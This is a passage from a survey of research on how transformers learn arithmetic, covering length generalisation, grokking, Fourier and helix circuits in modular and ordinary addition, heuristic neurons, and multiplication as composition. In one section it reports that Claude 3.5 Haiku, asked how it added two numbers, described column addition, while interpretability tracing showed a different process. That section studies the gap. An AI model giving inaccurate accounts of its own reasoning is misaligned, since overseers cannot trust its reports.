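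Models succeed more dependably with digit-aligned encodings, since those results hold for averages or medians over several runs. Extending to much greater lengths is still hard to do reliably in general, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

### Tasks with short programs

Transformers easily extend some tasks to longer inputs, even with ordinary encodings. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another, so that "2 5" gives 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was almost perfect on sequences of 100. At any length, the method is to find the two limits, look at the last number written, and either add 1 or stop.

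To explain which tasks extend, they used RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. It can change each token separately or combine tokens that meet some condition, but it has no loops or branches. Their version, RASP-L, also leaves out most arithmetic on position numbers. The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if

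- a single transformer can carry out the task at every length,
- a short RASP-L program can describe it, and
- the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Ordinary addition fails the second condition because finding the matching digits requires arithmetic on positions. Index hints let the model find them by searching for the same letter instead. In their experiments, models generalised to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP-L programs but not on tasks without them. The conjecture also correctly predicted a case that the lowest-degree rule of Abbe and colleagues got wrong.

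The weakness of this test is that researchers had to judge whether a short program existed by trying to write one, and failing to write one does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also casts doubt on the idea that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random weights starts out as a mixture of many computations.

Huang, Yang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture. They defined a limit transformer, an idealised transformer that accepts inputs of any length, and C-RASP, a related language built around counting. If a limit transformer can do a task, an ideal learner trained on long enough inputs will also get longer ones right. This covers every task with a C-RASP program. As in He and Wu's theorem, long enough training examples eliminate every wrong rule the learner might prefer.

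*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the ideal learner always chooses the simplest transformer that fits the data perfectly. Real training does not always do this. The ten runs by Zhou, Alon and colleagues fitted the same data but learned different functions, so they can't all have found the simplest transformer. Yet the theory predicts experimental results well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols classified strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on the tasks with C-RASP programs and fell steadily with length on the others, and this pattern held across random seeds.

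### How long the training examples must be

The theorem does not give the required training length. Izzo and colleagues provided the first estimates. For two one-layer limit transformers f and g, they prove that if the outputs agree to within ε on every input of up to N tokens, they agree to within a fixed multiple of ε on inputs of every length, for some N of order

max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ² / ε² }.

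Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position vectors, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, and τ is how far back the transformer can treat nearby positions specially.

The proof replaces a long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both transformers. Attention computes weighted averages, so if two thirds of the selected tokens in a long string are 1s, a short string with the same proportion gives nearly the same result. If the transformers agree on the short string, they must also nearly agree on the long one.

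The formula is more useful for judging what makes a task hard than for estimating how much data it needs. With 16 bits of precision and γ = 1, the first term is 65,536 tokens, and with γ = 0.5 it is about 4 billion, yet real transformers trained on sums with fewer than 100 tokens have learned to add longer numbers. But the formula implies that tasks with more symbols, or with finer distinctions between tokens, need longer training examples, and the team's experiments agreed with this.

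No such formula can cover every C-RASP task, because *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute the required length in general. The length is computable for a simpler class of fixed-precision transformers, but it can grow exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this to polynomial growth if the strings are measured in a compressed form. The subtitle of *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones", suggests that longer examples may also help more than extra short ones. The constants in its bounds are still too large for realistic estimates.

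### Learning length from a related task

The long examples can come from a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained only on reversed addition with up to 16 digits did not generalise to longer numbers. When the training also included reversed subtraction with up to 32 digits, the best runs could add numbers of about that length. Mixing in two parts of addition, adding without carries and marking where carries occur, had a similar effect.

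A control task with the same format as addition, in which the model only copied the first number, produced no transfer. This task made the longer positions familiar but did not require the network to match the digits of two numbers, which is further evidence that matching is the main obstacle. Transfer varied widely between random seeds and worked best when neither task was more than about twice as long as the other.

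### What fails first

Shintani examined the errors of a tiny one-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The sums were written with leading zeros and the digits in normal order, as in 49+07=056, and the model got 92% of them right. When Shintani added a leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The values had not changed, so the new layout alone caused the failure. Simplified versions of the digit-aligned encodings did not prevent it, but training on both layouts raised accuracy to 44%.

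The next problem was the hundreds digit. In sums of two-digit numbers, this digit is always 0 or 1 and shows whether the tens produced a carry. The network continued to treat it that way, so for 241 + 320 it favoured 0 instead of 5. Examples chosen to correct this mistake made it favour the right digit, while the same amount of other data did not.

Even then, few answers were completely correct. On three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network got the top two digits right 69% of the time, but the other two digits were also right in only 5% of those cases. Further examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries. In a larger, two-layer network, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. Examples aimed at those errors raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

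Because each repair added new kinds of examples, the later scores do not measure extrapolation from two-digit sums. They do show that a score near zero can result from several separate faults, so fixing one may barely change the score. The network was also extremely small, and larger networks may fail in a different order.

### Does digit alignment give away the answer?

Cho and colleagues aim to "inject the known structure of a task" into the transformer. Arguably, this gives away the part that the test was meant to measure. With the digits already lined up, the network only has to learn a table of 200 cases and pass on a carry. A score of 99% would show that it can apply a column procedure at new lengths, but not that it discovered which digits belong together.

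Every learner needs some bias, as the plus and quus problem shows, so it would be unreasonable to require a network to succeed without one. Even a standard encoding such as ALiBi has a bias, since it favours nearby tokens whether or not the task does. People don't discover column addition unaided either, because someone teaches them to line up the digits. But success with a broad bias is better evidence of an ability to learn rules than success with a bias that suits a single task.

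One way to tell them apart is to use the same encoding on another task. McLeish and colleagues trained transformers to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. As their design would suggest, Abacus embeddings did better than FIRE on longer numbers, with 69% accuracy compared with 55% on numbers of up to 30 digits. They did worse on longer lists, with 10% compared with 21% on lists of up to 30 numbers. Position coupling is even more specialised, because someone who understands the task has to decide which tokens share a position.

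Designers can also supply the procedure through the training examples instead of the encoding. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small non-transformer network that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learned decimal addition from 225 sums of at most three digits, and they found no errors in tests with up to 2,450 digits, the most that would fit in memory. But it was trained on every move and every written symbol of a program that already performed column addition.

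Pretraining can also give a model a broader bias that helps it add longer numbers. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million weights, on short reversed sums, without any of the addition-specific encodings. Before fine-tuning, the model could solve hardly any of these problems. After fine-tuning, versions that had received more pretraining on ordinary text and code were better at adding numbers longer than those in the fine-tuning data.

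## Whether networks learn a rule or many shortcuts

The ten networks that Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained all added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, and only longer sums showed that they had learned different methods. A test on randomly held-out problems shows even less about a network's method. Shintani took a random 80% of all two-digit sums and listed the digit and carry that each combination of digits produced in them. All the remaining sums could be answered from this list. When Shintani instead held out every sum with certain pairs of units digits, none of them could be answered from a list made in the same way. A network with a perfect score on the random test might therefore be using only such a list.

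Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a network while it works, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. If they identify the method the network uses, they can predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. They can also test their explanation by changing an internal value and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

### Grokking

Much of this work uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. With modulus p there are only p numbers and p² pairs to add, so an experimenter can test a network on every pair.

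Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, with no digits to show its size. In their best-known example, division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed almost no ability to fill in the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to get almost all of it right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

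The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. On one task, when the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table made the network take 40% to 50% longer to generalise. On some tables, the networks did not generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, more than halved the data required compared with most other changes to training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a part of the network that memorises examples competes with a part that computes answers by a general method. The general part can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Memorising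 fewer examples takes smaller weights, so a network that has grokked should lose the general method if its training continues on a much smaller set. Varma's team confirmed this prediction.

The delay itself is not a sign that a network is learning a rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks by controlling the size of the starting weights.

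### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked out the method it had learned. The transformer represents the numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation.

The network converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that sets how many times the wave repeats over the p numbers. It then multiplies these values to obtain the waves for the sum:

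cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when c equals a + b modulo p.

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2, because 9 − 7 = 2. For k = 1, each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Subtracting the right answer from the sum leaves an angle of 9 − 2 = 7 steps, which is a full turn. The table gives the scores for three values of k.

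| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One wave gives the right answer the highest score, but adding the others widens its lead over the wrong answers. The wider lead matters more when the modulus is large. With p = 113, a single wave gives the highest-scoring wrong answers a score of 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

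The formula with these five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of them from the output greatly increased the network's loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. This is unusually strong evidence for the explanation, because the parts of the output it leaves out were making the network's predictions slightly worse.

Nanda and colleagues could then track how the method developed during training. It began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, but accuracy on held-out pairs jumped only after about 9,400, when weight decay was removing what the network had memorised. Test accuracy therefore did not show that the network was developing a general method until thousands of passes after it began.

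### The pizza algorithm

Another network can complete the same kind of table by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Their standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A transformer with fixed attention weights, which could not use attention to multiply, learned a method they call the Pizza.

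The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the direction the hour hand points at half past one. The numbers 5 and 10 also add up to 3 modulo 12, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards half past seven. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line to find the sum, as if deciding which pair of opposite pizza slices the point falls in.

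The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the score for each answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the first factor shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite positions. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that inputs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. With only one circle left in place, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

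Each circle gives an unreliable answer, but combining the circles corrects most of their errors. It is hard to say whether the Pizza network has learned a rule or a collection of shortcuts, because its method for filling in the table is general but consists of several parts that each fail on predictable inputs.

Neither network has learned addition in general. With 30% of the table for training, each number appears as the first input in about 34 examples, so the held-out pairs combine symbols that appeared in training. The network has no symbol for a number outside the table, and its waves repeat every 113 steps, so it would give wrong answers under a modulus of 97. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97, leaving out zero, have the same table with the symbols renamed. A network trained on that table therefore has no way to distinguish addition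 from multiplication.

The waves suit tasks with this circular structure. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) confirmed by intervention that networks use them for modular addition and subtraction, but did not predict them for finding the larger of two numbers, which depends on order. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer used the same part for modular sums whether the problem gave the numbers directly or through variables. On its own, that part got 99.94% of the sums of plain numbers right.

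### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, without a complete arithmetic table or thousands of passes over one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four of these models, including Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. Each problem applied one of the four basic operations to two numbers, each small enough to be a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B).

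They located the relevant parts by activation patching, which involves running the model on one problem, replacing one internal value with the value from another problem, and measuring how much the answer changes. With everything else set to its average value, these parts, known as a circuit, reproduced 96% of the full model's performance. They measured performance as the score of the correct answer relative to the highest-scoring answer, on problems the model could already solve.

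Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and later layers did most of the computation for each operation. Many responded to simple patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron became active because the result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, or to a particular remainder. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly, but together they usually make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

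A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Some matches were loose, because the program required only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those the heuristic predicted. Switching off all the neurons matched to one type of heuristic gave better evidence. On problems where that heuristic should apply, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero.

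The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had also expected the model to fail where too few heuristics applied. On the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The heuristics were present but too weak or too irregular to produce the right answer.

### Numbers on a helix

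Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and found something closer to a single algorithm. Nikankin's team had also examined two of these models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. The position along the line gives the number's size, and the positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

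For 57 + 68 = 125, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, because 7 + 8 = 15 lands on 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum lands on 25, and the line helps to distinguish 25 from 125. The smaller circles make close answers easier to separate, because 125 and 126 are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 but only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100.

To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal representation of that number. Inserting the model's actual representation of the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. A helix described by nine values raised it by 7.21, 86% as much, while a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. They also replaced the activity of the most important neurons with fitted combinations of waves, which preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the neurons' real activity.

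The 96% measures whether Nikankin's team had found the right parts of the model, while the 75% measures how well a formula describes what some of those parts compute, so these percentages do not rank the two accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two input helices into the helix for the sum. The evidence for the helix was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and a more general description of the model's internal values worked better for some other tasks, such as whole-number division.

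The accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 is a heuristic for last digits, but it also responds to one position on a circle of period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic representations but consider them only part of a more varied mechanism.

### What Claude did and what it described

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path through the network combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. Another combined the last digits, 6 and 9, to get an answer ending in 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

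When asked how it got the answer, the model described ordinary column addition, with a carried 1, but the researchers' tracing showed no such sequence of steps. The model had learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but to compute them through a separate process of adjustment, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it computes them.

The part of the model that handled 6 and 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, which it could calculate by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the internal signal for "6 and 9" with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence of a reusable procedure, since a memorised publication date would not change in this way.

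The tracing method introduced in *Circuit Tracing* follows individual prompts, so it shows how Claude handled particular sums but not what share of all sums Claude handles the same way. It also traces them through a "replacement model" that only approximates the real one.

Models that write out their working may also compute differently. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave a fine-tuned model its own written reasoning for 100 sums. The model got 19% of the answers right when given two thirds of the reasoning and 89% when given all of it, so the written steps contributed to the answer. Attempts to change the carries inside the network did not support any simple account of how it computes them.

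### The same adder for months and hours

If a model had only learned a separate trick for each kind of question, a trick for adding numbers should not help with the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February, although it represents months in a circle and so might be expected to add modulo 12, like the small networks.

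Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving internal values between problems. When they copied the relevant values from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. In tests of this kind with months, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Copying values from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February. The same 28 neurons in one layer were involved in adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

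The model could not reliably use this adder for every related task. It got 82% of the questions about months right when the interval was at most a year, and most errors occurred when the count passed December. For some questions it got wrong, such as 20 months after October, its internal values contained the correct sum, 30, but it failed to convert 30 to June. It also failed when asked explicitly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, although it could handle the equivalent questions about weekdays, months and hours. The adding mechanism was general enough to serve several tasks, but the steps around it were tied to familiar kinds of question.

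### Where the range ends

These results make it hard to separate learning a rule from learning a set of heuristics. Suppose a model always finds the last digit of a sum exactly and estimates its size with an error below 5. Only one number has the right last digit and lies that close to the estimate, so the two partial methods together give an exact answer. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. If the error could instead reach 4% of the sum, the method would be correct for every sum below 125 but could fail for larger sums.

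A method can use memorised pieces without being a shortcut. Column addition relies on a memorised table of digit sums, but the same table works for numbers of any length. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 is no use outside that range. Nikankin and colleagues are therefore right that the heuristics they found are unlikely to cover all numbers, but the combination may still be correct within the range it covers. They also note that models which read each digit separately might work differently.

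A more useful question is where a model's method stops working, and the answer may not be a single length. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, as it added three 10-digit numbers. They found that its internal values vary smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential, which is what the columns to the right contribute to the current one. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is

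1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51.

The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If so, mistakes should cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, because a small error there can change the carry. The model's mistakes followed this pattern.

If a model carries this way, it can't reliably get some sums of longer numbers right. In 34,999 + 25,000, the potential at the first digit is 0.9999 and the carry is 0. Adding 1 to the second number makes the potential exactly 1 and the carry 1. With n digits to the right, the two cases can differ by as little as 10⁻ⁿ, so any fixed amount of random error will hide the difference once n is large enough.

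Random tests would mostly miss this. When two long random numbers are added, the potential in a given column falls within 0.01 of the threshold only about 2% of the time, whether the numbers have ten digits or a thousand. A model could therefore score well in that column at both lengths and still be guessing on sums like 34,999 + 25,000 with more nines. To find where the model starts to fail, testers have to choose such sums deliberately, which they can do if they know the mechanism.

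## Combining known steps in new ways

Addition repeats one small procedure in every column, but most mathematics combines several procedures. A model may have learned each of them without being able to use them together. Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine separately learned steps in ways that never occurred in training. Philosophers argued about whether neural networks could do this long before anyone tested it on a large scale.

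### The systematicity argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's objection of 1988 has five steps.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that thoughts have parts. The same parts, for John, Mary and loving, occur in both thoughts, and thinking responds to how they are arranged.
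4. The states of a neural network have no such parts. A designer could wire up a network that represents the first thought but not the second as easily as one that represents both.
5. Neural networks therefore either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by implementing a system of symbols, in which case the symbols do the explaining.

Most replies attacked the fourth step. Paul Smolensky showed that a network can represent "John loves Mary" by multiplying a vector for John by a vector for the role of lover, doing the same for Mary and the role of loved one, and adding the results. The network can then recover each part from this single pattern of activity. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that even if the parts can be recovered, they aren't present in the pattern the way words are in a sentence, so they can't cause anything. But in 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to turn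 compressed representations of active sentences directly into passive ones, without unpacking them first. Other critics pointed out that a symbolic program can also have a rule for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", so symbols don't guarantee systematicity either.

The argument is about what a design guarantees, so even if the argument is sound, training might still produce a systematic network. Only experiments can show whether it does.

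In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which recurrent networks learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions but saw "jump" only on its own. The networks correctly carried out only about 1% of the new commands that combined "jump" with other words. Lake and Baroni later trained networks on many small tasks that each required new combinations. *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024) used this method to bring a standard transformer close to human accuracy at combining functions. The transformer had no components designed specifically for handling symbols, so its accuracy must have come from this training.

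### Multiplication as a graph

Multiplication is a natural test of composition because it combines single-digit products, sums and carries. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represented such calculations as computation graphs. Each node is a value, and arrows lead to it from the values used to calculate it. To work out 7 × 49, we calculate 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then calculate 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, and write 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The graph's depth is the length of the longest path from an input digit to the answer. Its width estimates how many values a solver must track at once.

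The team also used logic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, and a problem that asks for the largest possible sum of numbers from a list when no two chosen numbers can be next to each other. On all three tasks, the accuracy of language models at the time fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time.

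To test whether these models had simply had too little training, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering most of the possible ones up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems within the trained range but failed on those with wider or deeper graphs. Training it on scratchpads that spelled out every step gave the same pattern. Continuing for 420,000 training steps, at a cost of $50,000, produced no sign of grokking.

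Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model had not learned the component operations in a general form. But products with larger computation graphs also involve longer numbers, and many transformers failed on longer numbers even in addition, so the failure on larger products can't be attributed to composition alone.

### Digits that a model can guess

Even when a product was wrong, some of its digits were usually right. Dziri and colleagues predicted which ones by calculating how much a few input digits reveal about each output digit. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known, the relative information gain is

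(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

Relative information gain is 1 if X settles Y completely and 0 if X reveals nothing about Y. In 347 × 862 = 299,114, the last digit depends only on 7 × 2 = 14, so its relative information gain from those two digits is 1. The first digits of the two factors also narrow down the first digit of the product, which must be 2 or 3 because a number in the 300s times one in the 800s lies between 240,000 and 360,000. The middle digits of the product depend on nearly all the digits of both factors. As expected from this measure, the models learned the patterns in the first and last digits, with or without a scratchpad.

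Guessing the first digit of a product from two other digits is a shortcut, but working out the last digit from the last digit of each factor is a step in ordinary long multiplication. The measure identifies digits that are easy to learn without distinguishing shortcuts from valid steps.

### Linearized subgraph matching

The paper's central hypothesis is that transformers solve such problems by "linearized subgraph matching". A subgraph is a piece of a calculation, such as all the steps that lead to 7 × 49 = 343. Linearizing it means writing those steps out in order as text. On this hypothesis, when a larger problem includes 7 × 49, the model reproduces text from its training data. It does well when the training data contain most of the pieces and badly when they don't, because it has no rule for making new ones.

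The team tested this by counting how often the pieces of each test problem occurred in the training data. Pieces of correctly solved problems were significantly more common than pieces of incorrectly solved ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but a model that was learning a rule imperfectly would also make fewer mistakes on the cases it had seen most often in training. Long multiplication, like column addition, also reuses memorised pieces.

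The errors within the written solutions are better evidence. The team compared each value with the correct one and with the values it should follow from. Single steps were usually right, and most wrong values came from correct operations on earlier mistakes. But when the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from that training set, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working with at least one error. In those cases, the written steps can't fully explain how the model got the answer. The team couldn't find the full explanation because it had no access to the models' internal values.

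### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

Later researchers could examine this more closely in small transformers. Yuntian Deng and colleagues developed one method for this in 2023 and 2024. They first train a model on full written working, then remove a few tokens from the start of the working at each stage. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 (408), followed by the answer, 408. By the end of training the model sees only the question and the answer, so it has to do the intermediate steps internally.

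In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained this way with one trained only on questions and answers. Both had two layers and multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers. The first got 100% of the answers right, and the second got less than 1%. A 12-layer model with ordinary training did no better, although other researchers had reached 95% with a model of 2 billion weights.

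Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call those of the two inputs a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The products that belong in column k add up to

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all i and j with i + j = k.

The digit to write in each column is the remainder when sₖ + rₖ₋₁ is divided by 10, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The next carry is the whole-number part of the quotient. For 12 × 34, the column sums from right to left are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and 1 × 3 = 3. We write 8, then 0 with a carry of 1, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

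In the successful model, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at the positions of earlier tokens, and the second layer collected the results needed for each column. The researchers could read the column total sₖ + rₖ₋₁ fairly accurately from this model's internal values, but not from the failed model's. The failed model, trained in the ordinary way, quickly learned the first digit and the last two, much as Dziri's measure would suggest, and later learned one more. It never learned the four middle digits, and changing the input digits that should have affected them often had too little effect.

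Adding a second training target, the column total, fixed this, and the model reached perfect accuracy without ever seeing written working. Two layers were therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, but ordinary training had failed to find the right weights. This counts against the suggestion in *Faith and Fate* that transformers may be inherently unable to do such tasks. The test problems were the same size as the training problems, so the result doesn't show that the model could multiply longer numbers.

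### Multiplication on a grid

Bai and colleagues blamed the failure on long-range dependencies, meaning that a middle digit depends on many inputs, some far away in the sequence. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a single line of digits and processing it all at once, whereas long multiplication on paper uses only neighbouring digits.

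Wei arranged two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds aᵢ × bⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the first column in effect collects 1, 2, 1. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1, which gives 1, 0, 2. The new 2 also becomes 0 and carries 1, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, the binary form of 9.

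A neural cellular automaton, a network that applies the same small rule to every cell and its neighbours, learned these steps with only 321 weights. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers trained on the same grid learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes this to attention weights that change with the size of the grid.

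Before the automaton started, the grid already contained every product of two bits, with products of equal weight lined up. Training also showed the network the correct next state from random points in the calculation. The result is therefore weak evidence that a network could discover the method, as with position coupling in addition. The highest bits still depend on information from the lowest, but that information now travels one cell at a time, and a number of n bits takes about n + 2 steps.

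### A fixed number of layers

A transformer can't add steps like this within a single prediction. Each layer uses the results of the one below, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it outputs a token, though each layer can do many operations in parallel.

This limit matters less for multiplication, because all the digit products can be calculated at the same time and there are parallel methods for adding them. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can in principle compute all the tasks in their study. The limit matters more for calculations with no known parallel method, such as squaring a number, keeping the remainder on division by a large number N, and repeating this a thousand times. Each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead without the factors of N.

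Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on how many operations a model can perform in succession, because the model feeds each written step back into its first layer. The number of successive operations then grows with the length of the text.

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) measured the difference with five operations on strings of symbols: reverse, substitute, duplicate, remove duplicates and rotate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on chains of one or three operations and tested it on chains of up to nine.

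| Training chains | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three operations | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| One operation | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three operations | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

A lack of layers probably explains only part of the low scores without written steps. A model of this size should be able to handle three operations, yet it got only 75.9% of three-operation chains right even after training on them. Written steps also make the task easier to learn, because each one is a short operation that the model has already practised.

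Accuracy also depends on what the model writes at each step. In the original format, each step listed the current string and the remaining operations. In versions of the experiment that kept one operation out of the training chains, average accuracy on seven operations fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when Liang and colleagues left out part of this information.

### Do errors have to accumulate?

Written steps allow longer calculations but create more opportunities for mistakes. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the probability that 100 of them are all right is

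0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Dziri and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that transformers will rapidly fail as problems grow. The arithmetic is correct, and it applies to people and other machines as much as to transformers. The conclusion depends on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the solver rarely recovers from them.

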